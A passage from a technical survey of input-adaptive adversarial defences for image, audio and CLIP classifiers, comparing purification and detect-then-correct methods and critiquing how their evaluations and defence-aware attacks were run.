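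The norm also depends on the image itself, so the rule can add more noise to a clean picture than to an attacked one. Suppose an attack raises the norm by 20. A plain picture whose clean norm was 20 below the mean would be at the mean after the attack and receive 50 steps, while an unusual but clean picture with a norm 20 above the mean would receive 73. How often this happens depends on how widely clean norms vary compared with the rise an attack causes.

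Another weakness of the linear rule is that a single extreme reference image can set n_max and so reduce the noise for everything else, which may be why the rule performed worse. With the linear rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.0% to 46.4%, although clean accuracy rose to 93.0%.

### What SSNI gained

Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three diffusion purifiers: DiffPure, GDMP and GNS. GDMP repeats a process like DiffPure's several times. GNS, which Lee and Kim developed, also runs several rounds but adds more noise in each one. The table gives the results for the sigmoid rule under PGD with EOT, at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each cell lists the accuracy with a shared noise level, then the accuracy with SSNI.

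| Dataset | Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 89.71% → 93.29% | 47.98% → 48.63% |
| | GDMP | 92.45% → 94.08% | 36.72% → 40.95% |
| | GNS | 90.10% → 93.55% | 56.05% → 56.45% |
| ImageNet | DiffPure | 68.23% → 70.25% | 30.34% → 33.66% |
| | GDMP | 74.22% → 75.07% | 0.39% → 5.21% |
| | GNS | 70.18% → 72.69% | 42.45% → 43.48% |

The main benefit was higher accuracy on clean images, which rose in every row. The effect on robust accuracy was less consistent. Each test used 512 images, so DiffPure's gain of 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to about three images. GDMP had the lowest starting robust accuracy and improved the most, but on ImageNet it still failed on about 95% of attacked images. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the same classifier's robust accuracy changed by less than half a point with each of the three purifiers.

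SSNI gives most clean images less noise, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it preserves accuracy better than lowering t* for every image would. In their ℓ2 tests, DiffPure with a shared level of 75 steps had a clean accuracy of 91.8%, below the 93.3% that SSNI achieved with t* = 100. A shared level would have to be lower than 75 to match SSNI on clean images, and it would probably be less robust. When Nie and colleagues went from 100 steps to 75, robust accuracy under a BPDA attack at 8/255 fell from 81.4% to 77.4%. With SSNI, robust accuracy under this type of attack stayed at about 82%.

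A direct test would compare SSNI with a shared level that gives the same clean accuracy, under the same ℓ∞ attack. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test. Lin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their shopping agent and found no benefit from estimating the level.

The attack on SSNI took only part of the defence into account. At each PGD step, the attacker recalculated the noise level for the current image and used it when computing the gradient. But the attacker tried only to raise the classification loss, and did not also try to lower the score norm, which would have made the defence add less noise.

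SSNI increased the time per image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. Using fewer steps on clean images could in principle save time, because DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t*. Sun and colleagues call the extra step lightweight, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for ImageNet, where the time rose by 61%.

### The attack bound hidden in t*

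SSNI chooses a noise level for each image, but always relative to t*, which Nie and colleagues set for a particular norm and bound. The level therefore still depends on the attack the defender assumes. In the table of noise levels, the same image with an average norm receives 50 steps if the defender expects ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and 38 if it expects ℓ2 attacks of 0.5.

DiffPure with SSNI had a clean accuracy of 93.3% in the ℓ∞ tests and 94.0% in the ℓ2 tests. As with TARO, this difference on clean images means the two tests measured differently tuned defences. The score norm adjusts the noise around an assumed bound but doesn't replace that bound.

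Sun and colleagues also prove that any shared noise level is a special case of SSNI, and that SSNI can produce a wider range of purified images. Both results hold for any rule that can vary the noise level between inputs, including one that picks levels at random. They show that a good rule could do at least as well as a shared level, but not that the score norm provides one.

### More noise where the classifier looks

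A single noise level may also not suit every part of an image. Pei and colleagues add strong noise to the regions that most influence the classifier and weak noise everywhere else. They reason that a perturbation does the most damage in those influential regions, and that weak noise preserves detail elsewhere.

To find these regions, they run the received image through the classifier and record how strongly each position activates the network at four stages. They mark every position whose activation exceeds a threshold at any stage. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was highest with 200 steps of noise inside the marked regions and 50 outside, whereas DiffPure uses 100 steps across the whole image.

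The diffusion model is built for images with the same amount of noise everywhere, so it cannot denoise such an image in the usual way. Instead, from step 200 down to step 50, it rebuilds only the marked regions. At each step, the surroundings come from the received image with a matching amount of noise, as in software that fills in missing parts of a photograph. From step 50 down, the model denoises the whole image.

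On CIFAR-10, this method had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a robust accuracy of 59.4% against PGD with EOT at 8/255, compared with 90.1% and 56.8% for DiffPure. On ImageNet, where Pei and colleagues used 400 and 200 steps, it reached 74.5% and 60.1%, compared with 72.9% and 48.2% for the best of DiffPure's three levels in the earlier table. These comparisons hold only within the paper, because Pei and colleagues' 56.8% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is almost nine points higher than Sun and colleagues report for the same architecture, bound and type of attack.

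The method adapts where the noise goes but not how strong it is, since the defender fixes both noise levels and the threshold in advance. It also relies on the attacked classifier to locate the important regions, which may be a weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' bus example, the perturbation had drawn the network's attention away from the main object. An attacker might deliberately move the marked regions away from the most damaging part of the perturbation.

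### Later work on strength per input

A defender can also keep treating an input until it looks clean, instead of measuring it once. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for pictures used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. The perturbations in these pictures are meant to spoil the fine-tuned generator's output, not to fool a classifier.

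The UDAP method runs an image through the generator's diffusion process towards noise and back, then measures the distance between the image and its reconstruction. In the paper's illustration, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.004 for clean images and 0.034, 0.056 and 0.669 for images from three types of attack. UDAP adjusts the generator's internal representation of the image until this distance falls below a preset threshold. Clean images need few rounds of adjustment, and the stopping rule roughly halved the computing time without much loss of quality.

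After one of the attacks, software could not find a face in 87% of the fine-tuned generator's pictures. UDAP reduced this to 14%, close to the 9% seen when the training images were clean. The reconstruction distance does not appear to measure ε, since it differed almost twentyfold between attacks that all make small, barely visible changes. It depends heavily on which part of the generator the attacker targets. UDAP does not need to convert the distance into an attack strength, because it uses the distance only to decide when to stop. The defender still has to choose the threshold, and an attacker who kept the initial distance below it would end the treatment early.

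A method can also adapt to its input without changing the strength of the correction. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, protect systems that recognise people by their voices. They first compared a full diffusion purifier for sound with a version that added the noise but never removed it. The two had similar error rates under attack, so they concluded that most of the protection came from adding noise. They then trained a network to predict helpful noise for each recording x:

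noise(x) = λ · u(x)/‖u(x)‖ + √(1 − λ²) · η

purified recording = w₁ · x + w₂ · noise(x)

Here u(x) is the network's output and η is random noise. Dividing u(x) by its length leaves only its direction, and λ, w₁ and w₂ are constants, so the recording determines the direction of part of the noise, but the amount is essentially the same for every input. Bai and colleagues call the noise input-adaptive and contrast it with SSNI, which varies the amount of ordinary random noise. Without the slow denoising stage, the method processes a recording in about 1.4% of the recording's duration.

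Nguyen and colleagues took the opposite approach to SSNI. Their method, NADD, adds more noise to every image, both before and during denoising. They argue that earlier purifiers used too little noise for fear of losing the image's content, which made them vulnerable to strong attacks. To preserve the content, NADD repeatedly corrects the image during denoising so that the result lies in a ring-shaped region around the original, neither too close to it nor too far away. NADD sets a minimum distance because attacked images tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a very small correction may leave the label wrong.

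NADD classified 44.2% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two percentage points more than the best earlier method. It took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure on the same hardware, mainly because it uses a faster type of diffusion model. It does not estimate how disturbed each image is.

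## Detecting an attack without estimating its size

In a detect-then-correct defence, the defender computes a signal from the input, compares it with a threshold and corrects the input only if the comparison indicates an attack. The defender has to choose both the threshold and the correction in advance.

### A one-step correction for a car-key locator

Kolli and colleagues defend a keyless-entry system that uses six sensors, four around the car and two inside it. Each sensor records an ultra-wideband radio pulse as a series of 1,024 values. A small network uses these values to classify the key's position as in front of the car, behind it, to its left, to its right, in the driver's seat or on the back seat.

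The network cuts each recording into four stretches and normalises them separately. The detector runs this step twice, once as trained and once with the momentum of the normalisation layers set to zero. Momentum controls how much weight these layers give to averages from earlier data, so at zero they presumably rely on the current input alone. The distance d between the two results is close to zero for clean inputs and tends to grow under attack.

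The defender then uses d to recompute the network's confidence. If the network gives class c the probability p_c, the new value is

q_c = exp(p_c/d) / Σ_k exp(p_k/d)

A small d exaggerates the differences between the classes, and a large d evens them out. The defender treats an input as clean if d is below 0.2 and the confidence score is above 0.98. Kolli and colleagues took both thresholds from the values they observed for clean samples.

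The first threshold is redundant. Even if the network gave one of the six classes a probability of 1, the confidence score would be 1/(1 + 5e^(−1/d)), which exceeds 0.98 only when d is below about 0.18. The confidence test alone therefore determines which inputs are flagged, and it also flags clean inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

The correction multiplies each value of a flagged input by

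σ(g) − sign(g)

where g is the difference between the two normalised results at that position and σ is the sigmoid. If g is positive, the factor lies between −0.5 and 0, and if g is negative, it lies between 1 and 1.5. Kolli and colleagues call this clipping, although it rescales the values. The larger the difference, the closer the factor comes to 0 or 1, so the correction either deletes the value or leaves it alone.

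The defence takes no gradient steps, because it has to run on a small computer in the car. Between one million and 50 million pulses arrive each second, and a defence that passes each input through the network many times would reduce throughput and use more energy. Kolli and colleagues add that gradients can vanish or explode over many steps. Their defended model takes up 162 kilobytes and, unlike AID-purifier, needs no second network.

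### Two signs that the attacks were weak

Kolli and colleagues trained on 231 of their 461 samples and attacked the other 230 at 15 levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 10. The table gives accuracy at five of these levels.

| Level | ε | FGSM, undefended | FGSM, defended | PGD, undefended | PGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 67% | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 9% | 56% | 75% | 82% |
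| 8 | 5.0 | 6% | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| 15 | 10.0 | 7% | 90% | 75% | 82% |

Averaged over all 15 levels, accuracy under FGSM was 78% with the defence and 22.6% without it.

The PGD results for the undefended network are implausible. One step of FGSM reduced accuracy to 6%, yet multi-step PGD left it at 75%. From level 3 upwards, accuracy under PGD does not change. This would happen if the steps were too short or too few for the attack to use the larger bounds. The 82% for the defended network is therefore poor evidence that it resists multi-step attacks.

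As with FADDefend, the defended accuracy under FGSM rises with ε, from 56% at level 5 to 90% at level 15. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker allowed a larger perturbation can still choose a smaller one. Replacing each level's figure with the lowest figure up to that level reduces the average from 78% to 62%. Kolli and colleagues attribute the rise to the sigmoid in the correction, which is plausible because a large FGSM perturbation could push the factors towards 0 and 1.

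They also describe their ε values as very high compared with those for images. But the radio signals range from about −3,000 to 3,000, so a bound of 10 is 0.17% of that range, while the usual bound of 8/255 for images is about 3% of the image range.

The paper's headline comparison is with adversarial training, which the defence beats by 53.3 points under FGSM and 60.9 under PGD. But the adversarially trained network was only 18% accurate under PGD at every level above the first. Guessing among six classes would give 17%, and the undefended network did far better, so the adversarial training had evidently failed.

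The detector identified at least 98% of inputs correctly but contributed little to robustness. When Kolli and colleagues removed it and rescaled every input, accuracy under attack changed by about one point at most. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 89%, a difference of about seven samples. They did not report an attack that took the detector or the rescaling into account.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

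Several detect-then-correct defences from 2025 and 2026 protect CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with text. An image encoder E turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP assigns the image to the class whose phrase has the embedding most similar in direction to the image's, so it can classify pictures without training on the task. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a model of this size, and it can damage the general ability that makes CLIP useful.

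Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). Their signal is the relative drift of the embedding when the defender adds random noise n to the image:

drift(x) = ‖E(x + n) − E(x)‖ / ‖E(x)‖

Small noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little. This "false stability" may occur because the attack has trapped the image in a region of wrong embeddings. Under stronger noise, the drift of attacked images rises disproportionately.

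If the drift is 0.2 or more, the defender treats the image as clean and classifies it with the random noise still added. Otherwise the defender runs a PGD search for the correction r that moves the embedding as far as possible:

maximise ‖E(x + r) − E(x)‖ over r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm

The final correction is a weighted average over the steps, with more weight on later ones. The search has no target. It moves the embedding away from its position after the attack, which may bring it closer to the right class.

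Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with ten-step PGD. It raised CLIP's average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% at an attack bound of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not the defence.

Xing and colleagues chose the threshold using only clean images, so the detector doesn't need ε. But they used two counterattack steps at the smaller bound and five at the larger, 4/255. Average clean accuracy was 61.5% without the defence, 59.8% with two steps and 56.0% with five. They acknowledge that the number of steps is hard to choose when the attack strength is unknown, and recommend no more than three, which is fewer than they used at 4/255.

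### Better signals

In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Brahma and Biswas measure drift at two noise levels and use the relative change between them. This directly uses the disproportionate rise that Xing and colleagues noticed. Suppose a clean image's drift grows from 0.20 to 0.22 between the two levels, while an attacked image's grows from 0.10 to 0.15. The attacked image drifts less at both levels, but its relative change is 50%, compared with 10% for the clean image.

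The defender corrects images whose relative change exceeds a threshold. It measures drift from the average embedding of several noisy copies, since a single copy gives an erratic result. Accuracy stopped improving at about ten copies. Clean and attacked images overlap in relative change, so raising the threshold leaves more clean images alone but misses more attacked ones. Brahma and Biswas used the same settings at both attack bounds, so unlike Xing and colleagues, they did not need to know ε. The loss of accuracy on clean images varied widely and was 11 points on a dataset of food photographs.

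*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes both the signal and the search in TTC. Its method, DOC, averages the change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies. A sigmoid converts this average into a weight between 0 and 1 for the counterattack, so images near the threshold get a partial correction. The paper's text says that a high score indicates an attack, but its formula gives the strongest counterattack to images with a low score, which is consistent with false stability. At each step, the search adds a random component at right angles to the gradient to explore more directions.

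Jiang and colleagues tested the two changes separately at 4/255. The new signal alone raised robust accuracy under PGD from 21.4% to 23.4% and clean accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2%. The new search alone raised robust accuracy to 31.8% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The better detection signal mainly helped clean images, and nearly all the gain in robustness came from the new search for a correction.

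*MAC*, the method in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), comes closer to estimating attack strength. It makes several altered views of the image and runs a counterattack on each, with a correction budget of 8/255. It then measures how far each view's embedding moves under another random alteration, such as a slight rotation or blur. The larger this movement, the more of the counterattack it applies, much as SSNI adds more noise to images with a high score norm. Finally, it averages the class scores over all views.

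On each of 20 datasets, the average movement rose steadily with the attack bound, but TTC's drift did not. On a dataset of sketches, the drift rose as the bound went from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255. TTC's drift can therefore separate attacked images from clean ones in some conditions, but it is unsuitable for judging an attack's strength.

The same tests showed that TTC depends heavily on the attack being short. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, its average robust accuracy on ten datasets was 6.8%, compared with 33.7% for MAC with the same correction budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.2% for TTC in what appears to be the same test. The two groups may have used different numbers of counterattack steps.

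### Correcting the embedding instead of the image

A counterattack changes the image to try to move its embedding in a useful direction. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) instead estimates the direction first and then moves the embedding directly.

1. Make five altered copies of the received image: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. Compute the drift from the embedding of the received image to that of each copy.
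3. Average the five drifts, and measure how closely each one agrees in direction with the average, using cosine similarity.
4. If the mean agreement is above 0.85, add seven times the average drift to the embedding. Otherwise leave it unchanged.

The printed formula measures drift in the opposite direction, which would move the embedding the wrong way, so the sign is probably a mistake. The reasoning is that a rotation, like the flip in FADDefend, partly undoes a perturbation, so all the copies of an attacked image drift back in roughly the same direction, while the copies of a clean image scatter. Because the rotation undoes only part of the attack, the defender moves the embedding further in that direction.

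The multiple of seven is fixed, but the length of the correction varies with the average drift. The exact multiple matters little above about three, because the defender rescales the corrected embedding to unit length. The threshold matters much more, because at 0.7 or below the defence also moves many clean embeddings, and clean accuracy collapses.

Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, DBD. They make copies of the image using 31 transformations, including cropping, compression and blurring, and keep the 16 copies for which CLIP's predictions are most confident. If the agreement in direction is above 0.8, they move the embedding by 2.5 times the average drift. Otherwise they use the average embedding of the copies. When they moved every embedding, going 2.5 times as far as this average instead of stopping there raised average robust accuracy from 34.8% to 92.1%.

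The table gives average results at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. The attack was PGD with ten steps, or 100 for DBD. Each row uses a different selection of datasets, so the last column gives TTC's result on the same selection. CLIP alone classified at most 0.2% of attacked images correctly.

| Defence | Datasets | Clean accuracy, CLIP alone | Clean accuracy, defended | Robust accuracy | TTC in the same test |
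|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | 61.5% | 56.0% | 20.6% | – |
| DOC | 16 | 61.5% | 58.3% | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| MAC | 5 | 67.1% | 66.6% | 36.8% | 23.9% |
| Two noise levels | 15 | 64.4% | 60.9% | 48.7% | 21.5% |
| ATAC | 13 | 62.6% | 60.2% | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| DBD | 10 | 63.7% | 64.1% | 91.3% | 27.2% |

### How an attack can give away the label

ATAC and DBD were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave unchanged any image that the model already gets wrong. Su and Balogh explain that the standard attack raises the loss for the true label and so pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class. Reversing that push moves the embedding towards the correct class, even for images that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

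They tested this explanation by varying how much the attack used the true label. On six datasets, ATAC's robust accuracy was 81.4% under the standard attack. It fell to 54.1% when the attacker stopped at the first wrong answer, and to 35.4% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. It was 37.5% when the attacker used no label and moved the embedding as far as possible.

Su and Balogh also raised the bound to half the range of pixel values, and robust accuracy increased to 88.7%. An attacker can turn every picture grey at that bound, so this accuracy must come from information that the perturbation contains about the label.

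Liu and colleagues ran a similar check in which the attacker used CLIP's own predictions instead of the true labels. DBD's robust accuracy on six datasets was then 66.8%, just below the clean accuracy of 67.5%. The defence had recovered the label the attack was pushing away from, and this label was now wrong whenever CLIP's original prediction was wrong.

The method with two noise levels also did better against larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, Brahma and Biswas report robust accuracy of 46.3% under 100-step PGD at 1/255 and 77.8% under ten-step PGD at 4/255. In a sound test, the second figure could not exceed the first. Brahma and Biswas note that drift may separate attacked images from clean ones better at larger bounds, but an attacker would have good reason to avoid perturbations that are easier to detect.

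### Attacking the detector and the correction together

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know about the defence, since the weights are public and a company can keep its defence private. Su and Balogh instead describe two attacks by an attacker who knows about the defence. Both replace the threshold with a steep sigmoid so the attacker can compute gradients through the decision.

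In the first, which they call Avoid, the attacker fools CLIP while making the drifts disagree, so that the defence doesn't correct the embedding. In the second, Lure, the attacker makes the drifts agree, which triggers the correction, and looks for a perturbation that leaves the label wrong afterwards. They built corresponding attacks on TTC. The table gives average robust accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

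| Defence | Standard PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

Avoid was the weaker attack on ATAC because raising the loss for the true label tends to align the drifts, which conflicts with its other aim. Lure does not have this conflict, and it also benefits from the size of the correction. A step of seven times the average drift can move the embedding far in the wrong direction if the attacker controls where the drifts point.

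Su and Balogh emphasise that ATAC keeps more accuracy than TTC and takes more than four times as long to attack. But the attack takes only about 0.65 seconds per image. They also used only ten optimisation steps, so a longer attack might reduce the remaining 7.2%.

The defence-aware attack on MAC runs all the views and counterattacks in the forward pass, then uses BPDA for the gradient. From this gradient, the attacker can learn how the final classification responds to the image, but not how to make the defence apply less of the counterattack. Jiang and colleagues do not report a defence-aware attack on DOC in their main paper, and Brahma and Biswas use only attacks on CLIP alone in their tests.

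### A gate in front of an audio purifier

Kayhan and Yan examine the value of detection more directly in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. They protect networks that distinguish genuine from synthetic speech. The attacker perturbs a synthetic recording so that the network accepts it as genuine. Purification is risky here because it can also erase the faint traces of synthesis that the network relies on.

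Their method, DGAP, first purifies the recording lightly with a diffusion model. The signal is the change in the network's score for "genuine":

gap = score before light purification − score after

Light purification should hardly affect an unattacked recording, but it should weaken a perturbation and lower the score of an attacked one. The gate therefore compares a recording's scores before and after light purification. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the defender discards the lightly purified version and purifies the original strongly. Otherwise, the network classifies the original unchanged. The threshold is the mean gap on unattacked recordings plus a number of standard deviations. Kayhan and Yan chose that number and both purification strengths using examples of three attacks.

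They measured performance by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the network rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts synthetic ones. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The table compares purification with and without the gate for two of the three networks, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. Purification strength is in diffusion steps, and the attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ bound.

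| Network | Purification | Steps | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | All inputs, best shared strength | 160 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| | All inputs, strong | 280 | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| | Flagged inputs only, strong | 280 | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| RawGAT-ST | All inputs, best shared strength | 160 | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| | All inputs, strong | 300 | 4.0% | 27.8% |
| | Flagged inputs only, strong | 300 | 1.3% | 11.7% |

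The second and third rows for each network differ only in the gate, which reduced the error under attack by more than half. The gated version had the lowest error under attack in all nine combinations of three networks and three attacks.

The gate only decides whether to purify a recording, and flagged recordings get the same treatment as they would without it. The improvement must come mostly from the genuine recordings in the test, which now reach the network unchanged and are easier to tell apart from purified fakes. The gate also saves time. On AASIST, an unattacked recording took 8 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds for strong purification alone.

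Kayhan and Yan then tested an attacker who ran the full defence, including the gate, on each candidate recording. The attacker used BPDA for the gradient and averaged over eight random runs with EOT. The gate flagged 33% of attacked recordings for AASIST and 34% for RawGAT-ST, down from 93% and 94% under the ordinary attacks. Most of the attacked recordings had gaps just below the threshold, so they skipped strong purification.

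The gate's advantage over purifying every input nearly disappeared. Under attack, the error on AASIST was 25.0% with the gate and 26.7% when every input received the same purification. On RawGAT-ST, it was 13.3% and 14.2%. Each test used 120 genuine and 120 synthetic recordings, so the differences are only one or two recordings of each kind. Rounding the sound values more coarsely, a much simpler defence, did better on AASIST, at 16.7%. DGAP still reduced the error well below the undefended 64.2% on AASIST and 23.3% on RawGAT-ST, and disturbed unattacked recordings less than uniform purification.

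The attack used 20 steps, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. They suggest varying the strength of the light purification at random, or checking each recording at several strengths, so that the attacker cannot aim for a gap just below a known threshold. Random variation alone may not be enough, because EOT lets an attacker average over it.

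## What each design assumes about the attacker

The attacker who defeated Kayhan and Yan's gate avoided strong purification by keeping most recordings just below the gate's threshold. A defence that estimates the size of an attack has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can change the estimate can also change the correction. The case for estimating before correcting depends on four premises.

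1. A perturbation leaves a trace that the defender can measure.
2. The trace grows with the perturbation size.
3. The attacker cannot suppress the trace without weakening the attack.
4. Errors in the estimate cost little accuracy.

### Pushing the estimate down or up

An attacker can benefit from an estimate that is too low or too high. If it is too low, the correction is too weak to remove the perturbation, as with the correction of 0.02 in the two-dimensional example. To cause this, the attacker needs a single perturbation that both fools the static model and keeps the trace small.

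If the estimated bound is too high, the correction itself can cause a misclassification. A diffusion purifier adds so much noise that it erases the features of the class. A defence that moves the input in a particular direction moves it too far, and if the direction is wrong, even a clean input can get the wrong label. An attacker who aims for a high estimate therefore doesn't have to fool the static model. They could also slow the service down, since a diffusion purifier takes longer when it adds more noise.

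The defender can cap the correction, as SSNI's sigmoid rule does. But the cap has to be high enough for the strongest attack the defender expects, so choosing it requires an assumption about ε.

The claim that hiding the trace weakens the attack applies only when the attacker wants a low estimate of the attack bound. An attacker who wants a high estimate has no reason to hide the trace. In Su and Balogh's tests on ATAC, the attack that triggered the correction and made it go wrong did more damage than the attack that avoided triggering it.

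### Traces and their size

Many detectors work well against attackers who ignore them, which is the main evidence that perturbations leave a trace. *KoALA* (2025) combines two measures to detect different kinds of perturbation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence responds to small changes spread over many values, while a similarity based on the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values differ, responds to large changes in a few. The paper includes a proof that the detector is correct under stated conditions, and in the experiments the detector consistently found attacked images that met them. However, a defence-aware attacker would look for perturbations that violate those conditions.

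*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) raises a more general objection. It examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the methods missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. A defender can reasonably reply that the trace only has to appear in perturbations that change the label and that an attacker can find. But then whether there is a trace depends on how hard the attacker tries to avoid leaving one.

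There is also some evidence that the trace grows with the size of the perturbation. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, score norms rose with the attack bound, and Shi and colleagues found the elbow of their auxiliary loss slightly above the true ε. As the perturbation gets larger, however, the distance to the decision boundary shrinks and then grows, and the embedding drift in TTC rose and then fell on one dataset.

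A trace that grows steadily under one attack may grow at a different rate under another, so the defender has to calibrate the estimator on known attacks. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) deals with a related problem, in which the attacker can use several kinds of attack at once. The method combines several detectors to minimise the success of the strongest attacker. When its assumptions fail, the detection error still has an upper limit, but this limit depends on a statistical distance between the known attacks and the new one, which the defender cannot measure before the new attack appears. A rough ranking of inputs may still be enough to choose a treatment if errors do little harm.

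### What it costs to hide

A linear approximation shows when hiding the trace would weaken an attack. Let g be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input, and v the gradient of the trace. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ and the trace by about v·δ. An attacker with an ℓ2 bound of ε who ignores the trace can raise the loss by ε‖g‖. If they also have to leave the trace unchanged, δ must be at right angles to v, and the largest possible increase is

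ε‖g‖ sin θ

where θ is the angle between g and v. At 90 degrees hiding costs nothing, and at 60 degrees the attacker keeps 87% of the effect.

In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of the auxiliary loss |x₂ − 4x₁/3| is about 10 degrees from that of the classification loss, so an attacker who avoids raising the auxiliary loss keeps only 18% of the attack's effect. If the values of each natural input instead always added up to 0.7, and the defender used |x₁ + x₂ − 0.7| as the trace, the attacker would keep 95% of the effect. The original attack would already be hidden, because the attacked input (0.2, 0.5) has a trace of zero.

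An image has thousands of values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are almost at right angles. Hiding the trace therefore greatly weakens the attack only if the trace and the classification loss respond to much the same changes to the image. Shi and colleagues have reason to expect this, because their classifier and auxiliary task share an encoder. But an attacker can also exploit the curvature of a real network, which this approximation ignores.

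### Evidence for a trade-off

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) contains an early version of the trade-off argument. The perturbations that fool both a classifier and a detector are a small subset of those that fool the classifier, so the pair should be harder to fool. In the paper's experiments, however, an attacker fooled a fixed detector together with the classifier. A detector trained to keep up with such attacks was considerably harder to fool. The small size of the subset offers limited protection because an attacker needs only one perturbation and can search for it with gradients.

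Researchers have developed the argument further for defences that first identify the type of perturbation, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. These defences identify the type because one network may not be able to resist every type. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) calls two types mutually exclusive if every possible model has an average error rate of at least 1/C against them, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this means an error rate of at least 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

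Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, propose a pipeline called PROTECTOR. One network identifies the perturbation type, and a second network, adversarially trained against that type, classifies the input. They prove, for a toy task, that different types of attack produce different distributions of inputs, so the types can be told apart. They also argue theoretically that the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first network and fooling the second. An ℓ∞ perturbation made to look like an ℓ2 one goes to the network trained against ℓ2 attacks, which may resist it because of that resemblance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, when the attacker could use ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by over 5%.

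This trade-off cannot hold for every task. The two-stage pipeline takes an input and returns a label, so it is also a model, and no model resists both perturbation types if they are mutually exclusive. Identifying the type also leaves the size unknown, so the trainer of each specialised network still has to assume a bound.

### A video defence with a selector

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, tested this idea by attacking both stages together. Their defence, MultiBN, protects networks that recognise human actions. Each batch-normalisation layer has three branches: one for clean videos, one for norm-bounded perturbations, and one for physical-style attacks such as a sticker in the picture. A second network, the selector, classifies the input and weights the branches accordingly.

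The defence was trained on clean videos, on PGD attacks at 4/255, and on attacks that fill a 30 × 30 rectangle in each 112 × 112 frame with arbitrary values. On UCF-101, a dataset of videos showing 101 actions, it classified 34.8% of videos correctly under every attack tested, including two kinds absent from training. The best of the four existing training methods it was compared with reached 17.3%.

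In the joint attack, the attacker maximised

L(x + δ, y) + λ · L_sel(x + δ, k)

where L_sel is the selector's loss and k is the correct input type. A positive λ rewards the attacker for misleading the selector. Accuracy was lowest at λ = 0 and rose as λ moved away from zero in either direction, so trying to mislead the selector only weakened the attack.

Mao et al. and Shi et al. saw similar patterns with their own added loss terms, but Lo and Patel's result is better evidence. Lo and Patel replaced the selector's hard choice of branch with a smooth approximation, so the attacker could follow gradients through both the selector and the classifier even at λ = 0. In the other two defences, the attack at λ = 0 did not take the correction into account.

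The attack may still have been too weak. It used only five steps in the standard setting, and its added term rewards any mistake by the selector, regardless of which branch the video then goes to. A more careful attacker would target each of the two wrong branches in turn, steering the selector towards that branch and optimising the perturbation for it, and then keep the better result.

### Trade-offs in defences that later failed

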